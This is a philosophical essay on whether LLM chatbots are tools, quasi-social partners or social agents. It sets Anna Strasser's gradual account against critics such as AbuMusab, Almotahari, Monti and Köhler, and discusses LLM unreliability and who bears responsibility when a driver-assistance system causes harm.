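It is unclear what this scale measures. A dog has wants and feelings but can't discuss a hotel booking, while an LLM can discuss the booking but probably has no feelings about it. Which of them comes closer to an adult partner depends on which abilities matter for the purpose. A single scale from tool to person would therefore leave out much of what Strasser wants to describe. Her pairs of concepts describe it better, because a system can be high on one and low on another.

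Strasser had warned of a different problem with this project in the slides. Someone who adds a third category between tools and social agents "will then have two in-betweens that we cannot conceptualize". If the new category is "quasi-social", some systems will fall between tools and quasi-social partners, and others between quasi-social and full partners. Each further category adds another gap, so she argued for a gradual approach.

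The warning is correct but less damaging than it sounds. "Orange" is a useful word even though some shades lie between orange and red, and other categories along a spectrum can be useful too, as long as nobody expects them to have sharp boundaries. Law and ethics sometimes need a sharp boundary, for instance to decide who pays when a machine causes harm. A spectrum doesn't provide one, so people would have to choose where to draw it, as they do when they set a voting age.

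Strasser also mentions that rivers in India, New Zealand and Canada have received legal personhood, which shows that a society can revise the boundary between persons and things. But people can give a river legal standing without believing that it takes part in conversation, so the ethical status of machines is a separate question from their status as conversational partners.

### Why Strasser does not want to talk to LLMs

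"I don't want to have conversations with LLMs", Strasser wrote in the 2024 slides, adding that she would find it terrible if her talk served only as a prompt or as training data. It makes "an essential difference" to her whether she is dealing with an LLM or a human being. At the start of the same talk, she asked whether it would be deeply unsettling if exchanges with software became the most meaningful social interactions in someone's life. One of her examples was users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who felt in 2023 that they had lost their best friend because of an update.

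In the 2025 paper, Strasser turns to the wider effects of careless use, especially in education. She starts with the unreliability of LLMs, which are not trained to produce true statements and often make errors that sound convincing. One of her examples is a *Guardian* report about mushroom-picking guides on Amazon, apparently written by AI, that described poisonous mushrooms as edible. She thinks LLMs make up facts and references because of how they work, and that developers cannot remove this fault entirely, although systems with additional checks can filter out some of the errors.

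Readers also have trouble telling which texts come from a machine. Strasser cites an experiment by Catherine Gao and colleagues in which scientists mistook 32% of ChatGPT's abstracts for human work and 14% of the human abstracts for ChatGPT's. In a 2023 study of 14 software detection tools, none reached 80% accuracy and only five exceeded 70%. The models and detectors tested are now several years old, but Strasser's argument depends only on readers being unable to tell with certainty whether a machine wrote a text.

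Together, the two problems could lead to what she calls an epistemological crisis. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer will look for another source, but that source may contain unchecked machine-generated text too. The usual ways of deciding what to trust then stop working. A third problem makes this worse, because checking an answer takes expertise that students may never acquire if they leave summarizing and arguing to a machine. Strasser therefore wants schools to keep teaching these skills and to have students practice correcting an LLM's output. She also wants labels for machine-generated text and protected collections of sources that human experts have verified.

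The "crisis" is a risk, and Strasser has not shown that it is happening. Her reasoning is strongest for beginners, who are least likely to notice an error. It is weaker where people can check an answer without relying on another text, as when a programmer runs code.

None of this conflicts with her view of what a chat is. Her conditions for taking part in a joint action concern coordination, and they don't require a partner to be truthful or well informed. The chatbot could plan the Lisbon days carefully around Mira's father and still recommend a hotel that doesn't exist. People can also be both responsive and unreliable, and we don't conclude that talking to them is tool use. Describing an exchange as quasi-social also doesn't imply that anyone should want more of it.

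The 2025 paper calls LLMs "tools" throughout. This is consistent with Strasser's view, because she rejects only the claim that people always use LLMs as mere tools. A student who has one write an essay may be using it that way. The two positions even support each other to some extent. A system that responds to what a person says, in fluent and confident language, invites the trust that people normally give to a knowledgeable partner. Mira has more reason to check the hotel than she would with a printed list, because a conversation that has gone well so far can make her forget to.

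## Rival answers and the points on which they part

Critics object to Strasser's middle position from both sides. AbuMusab, in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, thinks that chatbots should count as full social agents. Other philosophers think that even calling machines "quasi-social" credits them with too much. Several of these critics no longer hold the view that Strasser first set out to refute, that a machine cannot act at all. They grant that some machines act, and disagree about what else a partner needs.

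### Does a partner need feelings?

Franda and Sansò (2025), in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, accept that chatbots and automated trading systems act with purpose. They also accept the term "quasi-social" for young children and animals, who take part in social exchange without an adult's cognitive abilities. But they reject the term for machines because machines have no emotions. Emotions help children and animals connect with others, even if they don't fully make up for missing cognitive abilities. Franda and Sansò therefore call machines non-social agents, able to pursue a purpose but not to enter a genuine social relation.

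Strasser's comparison between machines and small children fails if children can be partners only because they have feelings. Feelings plainly help children act as partners. A toddler's frustration with a jammed toy shows the adult that it is time to help, and the toddler's delight when the toy works makes both of them want to carry on.

Strasser's nearest reply to this objection came four years before it, when she wrote that machines are unlikely to have consciousness or emotions and that a gradual account need not require them. She was discussing moral agency, however, and did not argue that partners can do without emotions. A gradual account allows minimal cases to lack some conditions of full agency, but it doesn't specify which ones.

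To fill this gap, Strasser could ask what emotions do in an interaction and whether something else could do the same job. The toddler's frustration carries information. A machine could signal that it is stuck, or notice from a person's words that they are losing patience, without feeling anything, so multiple realization helps her here. The toddler's delight is harder to replace because it gives the child its own reason to continue.

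But not every social exchange seems to need such a reason. Franda and Sansò themselves list trading among the actions people usually regard as social, and two strangers who trade shares need not feel anything about each other. Franda and Sansò could answer that both traders are at least capable of feeling, but they would then have to explain how a capacity that neither trader uses makes the trade social.

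An experiment could settle part of this dispute. People could work on a task with a machine that reports its difficulties and responds to theirs, and then with a human partner. If they coordinated equally well with both, feelings would not be necessary for coordination. The experiment would not test the claim that a relationship needs feeling on both sides. Franda and Sansò's case is strong for friendship but weaker for planning a trip.

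### Respect, norms and cooperative speech

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from Paul Grice's theory that conversation is a joint activity in which speakers fit their contributions to its accepted purpose. Almotahari argues that a cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for the other person, a disposition to give that person's conversational goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. In a joint activity, anyone who receives this respect should return it, since benefiting from it without doing so is free riding.

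Almotahari then argues that if an LLM had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. Someone who walks away from a person in mid-sentence owes an apology or an explanation, but someone who closes the tab while an LLM is still answering owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that LLMs have no discursive respect and are not cooperative speakers. On this view, people may still learn things from LLMs, but roughly as they learn the time from a reliable clock.

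Some people feel that they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who dislike hurting a dog in a video game even though they know it isn't real. Almotahari also rejects the suggestion that LLMs have "quasi-respect", arguing that anything that played the same part in a conversation as respect would also create a duty to return it, and that there is no such duty. This argument matters for Strasser because it could also be used against other "quasi" concepts.

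But the argument depends on where the duty comes from. Almotahari suggests that it comes from vulnerability, since disrespect can make a person feel small and an LLM cannot suffer in this way. The definition of discursive respect, however, does not require vulnerability. A system that always gave its user's goal the proper weight and acted on it would fit the definition even if nothing could hurt it, yet closing the tab would wrong nobody. The missing duty may therefore show only that LLMs can't be hurt.

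Almotahari also argues more directly that LLMs are trained to produce plausible continuations of a text, true or not, and often state falsehoods. That is hard to reconcile with a disposition to get things right for the listener. This is better evidence because it concerns how LLMs behave, but it counts for less as developers train models to answer correctly and to admit what they don't know.

Strasser can accept Almotahari's conclusion without giving up her own. Almotahari concedes that talk with very young children is not cooperative conversation in Grice's sense either. The adult acts as a caretaker and does most of the conversational work, and nobody expects the child to return the adult's respect. In 2023, Strasser and Schwitzgebel suggested that future LLMs might be junior participants, and their suggestion fits this kind of case. An LLM could therefore fail Almotahari's test and still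 be a partner in the way a two-year-old is.

In one respect, an LLM is less like the two-year-old than this reply assumes. Almotahari observes that we don't expect a very young child's remarks to carry the usual implicatures, the things a speaker suggests without saying. If a woman invited to a party answers that she has to babysit, an adult understands that she isn't coming. AbuMusab cites tests in which GPT-4 interpreted 84% of such exchanges correctly, compared with 86% to 92% for people. Almotahari takes the absence of implicature as a sign that Grice's principle does not apply. Judged by that sign, a chat with an LLM looks more like a conversation between adults. Almotahari could still reply that interpreting hints well is a skill rather than a form of respect.

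Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, applies a more demanding standard, taken from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In Habermas's theory, a speaker implicitly claims that a statement is true, appropriate and sincere. Each claim depends on a relation to something beyond language. Monti argues that a chatbot lacks all three relations. It has no experience of the world to check a statement against, no place among others as their equal, and no inner states to be sincere about.

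Monti adds that a chatbot cannot reconsider the norms that govern it. If its developers ban certain words, it cannot use them, and it cannot contest or revise the ban. Monti therefore calls LLM-based chatbots "linguistic machines", which perform like speakers but are not communicative agents. Systems that explain their answers would come closer to a real exchange of reasons, but would still not share a life with the people they talk to.

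Strasser partly agrees, since the AI-stance treats machines as unable to choose or evaluate ends. She denies only that a partner needs this ability, and a two-year-old cannot revise the norms of conversation either. Monti could answer that the child is growing into a community whose members give each other reasons, which is how Habermas thinks anyone becomes a responsible speaker. Children do differ from chatbots in this way, but the difference concerns what the child will become, and an adult playing with the child today already has a partner.

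The example of banned words is weaker evidence than it seems. An employee may also be unable to lift a company's ban on a word but can explain why the ban is foolish, and an LLM can produce such an explanation too. The important question is whether the LLM's judgment depends on the quality of the reasons. To test this, researchers could give a model two equally well-written arguments against one of its rules, one good and one bad. If only the good argument changed its judgment, and the change carried over to new cases, the result would count against Monti's claim about norms but leave the claim about a shared life unaffected.

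Monti also places chatbots in a category between tool and partner, the "linguistic machine", because people work out what they need and value partly through conversation, and a chatbot, unlike a hammer, can influence the words in which they do so. Developers can shape the chatbot's values in advance, but an ordinary user cannot change them by arguing with it. Monti's category therefore describes a one-sided influence, whereas Strasser sees the beginnings of a shared activity.

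### Is the ability to converse enough?

AbuMusab assumes that chatbots are agents and argues that the ability to converse makes them social ones. A system has this ability if it gives coherent and relevant replies, copes with unexpected turns, and keeps this up for a reasonable time. AbuMusab suggests that a success rate of about 70% is acceptable. These criteria exclude customer-service bots that only offer a menu, and a teddy bear that says "hi" when a child squeezes its paw. AbuMusab does not require beliefs, desires or consciousness.

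The best argument for this is an analogy with flying. Insects and birds have very different bodies and fly at very different speeds and heights, yet both fly. A creature doesn't need hollow bones or a certain wingspan to count as flying, so something shouldn't need a human mind to count as conversing. AbuMusab adds that social agency has many dimensions and comes in degrees, but that even a low degree is enough to make something a social agent. Similarly, a light object has less mass than a heavy one, but it still has mass.

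This position is closer to Strasser's than it first appears. AbuMusab's chapter appears in an anthology Strasser edited, and in it AbuMusab treats her and Schwitzgebel as allies against all-or-nothing accounts. All three think that talking to an ordinary teddy bear is one-sided. The disagreement between Strasser and AbuMusab is partly verbal, since she calls the lower part of the same scale quasi-social and AbuMusab calls it social.

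They do differ over the role of social acceptance. For AbuMusab, a chatbot's status as a conversational partner depends partly on collective acceptance, as the status of a banknote does. The chatbot must be able to converse, and people must also treat the exchanges as conversations. If everyone regarded its replies as search results, it would not count as a conversational partner.

Collective acceptance can determine whether a piece of paper is money, but not whether someone can converse. Enslaved people were no less able to converse when a society refused to accept them as partners in conversation. AbuMusab sees the danger of leaving such questions to a majority, but doesn't say how many people must agree. Strasser avoids this difficulty when she asks what a machine contributes. But her most minimal version of commitment, which only the human needs to feel, makes her account partly dependent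 on human attitudes again.

AbuMusab discusses an experiment in which Grynszpan and colleagues seated two people on either side of a curtain and had each turn a knob that was physically linked to the other's. Sometimes a robot took over for one of them without the other's knowledge. With a human partner, participants showed "intentional binding", in which an action and its effect seem closer together in time. Psychologists use this as an indirect measure of the sense of being in control. With the robot, the binding disappeared. Since participants still thought their partner was human, the difference must have come from how the partner behaved rather than from their attitude.

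AbuMusab replies that the experiment involved physical movement and that a chatbot might produce a different result, especially if it answered at human speed and sometimes started the conversation itself. That may be so, but it would have to be tested. Synthese's call for papers *Artificial Joint Intentionality*, with a deadline in July 2026, lists as a topic whether it matters if a person thinks of an AI system as a tool or as a partner. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same LLM and the same task, but telling only half of them that it is a search tool. If the conversations developed in the same way, the LLM's abilities would matter more than whether people accept it as a partner.

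In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) warn that calling a machine a partner can tacitly credit it with features it lacks. We expect human partners to share some of our goals, to be trustworthy and to respect agreements. Schmidt and Loidolt quote Strasser's criterion of exchanging social information as one proposal that needs closer examination.

Schmidt and Loidolt instead ask whether the machine shares a goal with the human, and whether people have fully anticipated what it may do. When a person sets the shared goal and the machine pursues it in ways that nobody fully anticipated, they call this "cooperation", a weak kind of partnership. They reserve "social partnership" for participants who are broadly on a par. Mira's planning session would be cooperation, because she chose Lisbon and nobody wrote the chatbot's suggestions in advance. This description is more informative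 than either "social" or "quasi-social" because it specifies who set the goal. Unlike AbuMusab's term, though, Strasser's prefix at least signals that people shouldn't expect everything they would from a friend.

### Who is responsible when a fast system causes harm?

AbuMusab shares Strasser's view that a social agent need not be a moral one. In her 2021 paper on responsibility, Strasser adds that even a moral agent may have an excuse. She assumes that some machines could have a minimal form of moral agency and asks how a machine and a person would then share responsibility.

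Her answer uses two kinds of criteria. Interaction-related criteria concern what each participant could do at the time, such as anticipate the other, foresee the consequences and step in. A participant with greater abilities of this kind bears a greater share of responsibility. The other criteria are socially constructed responsibility relationships, which assign shares in advance. Parents, for example, answer for their children whatever happens in a particular game.

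With adults and children, both kinds of criteria usually give the same result, because adults generally foresee and control more. The criteria sometimes conflict, as when a child notices a danger the parent has missed. Strasser thinks the parent's standing responsibility should then carry more weight. Conflicts are common with machines. A machine may react faster than its user, who often cannot predict what it will do, but existing rules hold only humans responsible.

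Strasser lets the existing rules prevail for parents but not for machines. She argues that the rules about parents reflect the usual difference in ability between parents and children, while the rules about machines treat every machine as a tool. If society revised the rules about machines, a machine could sometimes bear more responsibility than its human partner. People might still have a duty to learn about a system before using it, and there might also be good reason to ban some systems, such as killing drones.

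*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) had already defended a different approach. Köhler grants that some machines are agents. The program AlphaGo Zero, for instance, represents the state of a Go board, aims to win and chooses moves accordingly. But Köhler distinguishes using an agent from collaborating with it. A passenger in a self-driving car intends to get home, and the car need only aim at the destination. Neither needs the intention that they drive there together, which Bratman's account of joint action would require.

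Köhler's model is a police dog. The dog acts, but its trainers and handlers must prepare it properly, warn others of the risks and avoid needless danger. If they fail and the dog hurts someone, they are responsible. Köhler applies this even to an example from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, in which an adult supervises a child who does most of the work in a bank robbery. Nyholm thinks the two collaborate, but Köhler thinks the adult uses the child as an instrument.

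Strasser's earlier work contains a reply to Köhler, though she did not write it as one. She rejects Bratman's conditions, which small children cannot meet. The robbery is also a poor guide to how adults and children normally act together. More importantly, she points out in her 2022 chapter that people can serve as tools and still be social agents. A handler can likewise use a police dog as a tool and work with it as a partner. Köhler may therefore be right about who answers for the harm even if the handler and the dog act together.

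Suppose Jonas is driving a car with an assistance system that can brake and steer, though he can override it. One wet evening, the system mistakes a reflection for a pedestrian and, within a fifth of a second, swerves into a cyclist. Jonas has his hands on the wheel and his eyes on the road. Nothing in the manual or his experience had led him to expect this, and no driver could have reacted in time.

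By Strasser's interaction-related criteria, Jonas had almost no influence on the swerve, so his share of the responsibility is small. The system bears the larger share, provided it has minimal moral agency. Under the existing rules, only Jonas and the manufacturer could be responsible. If neither could have foreseen the swerve, there is a responsibility gap, which Strasser would fill by assigning a share to the system.

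Strasser's account requires that both partners can intervene, which raises a difficulty in this case. Jonas could intervene during most of the journey, but not during that fifth of a second. The system seems more responsible because it acted so fast, but for the same reason it is doubtful that it and Jonas were acting together at that moment. Strasser could answer that the interaction is the whole journey, and that a joint action can continue while one partner acts alone. That is reasonable, but she would have to say where an interaction begins and ends.

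Köhler would ask what the people involved knew and did. If the manufacturer sold the system knowing that it was unpredictable on wet roads, the manufacturer was reckless and is responsible. If the system was reliable but some risk remained, responsibility depends on how likely and serious the harm was, and on whether the manufacturer had tested the system and warned drivers. If everyone took due care and the risk was low enough to accept, the collision was an accident for which nobody is morally responsible, and Köhler sees no responsibility gap.

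Köhler's approach handles this case better because the manufacturer can learn from it what to test and drivers can learn what to find out, whereas blaming the system changes nothing. Strasser herself recognizes the problem that a machine cannot suffer from punishment. She suggests liability insurance as a temporary solution, so that the cyclist would at least be compensated. But insurance can pay the cyclist without anyone holding the machine morally responsible, just as a dog owner's policy can pay for a bite. Blaming the machine could even give a careless manufacturer an excuse.

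Strasser's proposal would be more attractive if blaming a machine could achieve something. It could if the machine understood criticism of the swerve, recognized what it had done wrong and drove differently for that reason. Köhler's argument does not cover such a machine, because Köhler assumes that current machines are not moral agents. Köhler accepts that if a machine were a moral agent, we should judge it as we judge an adult human.
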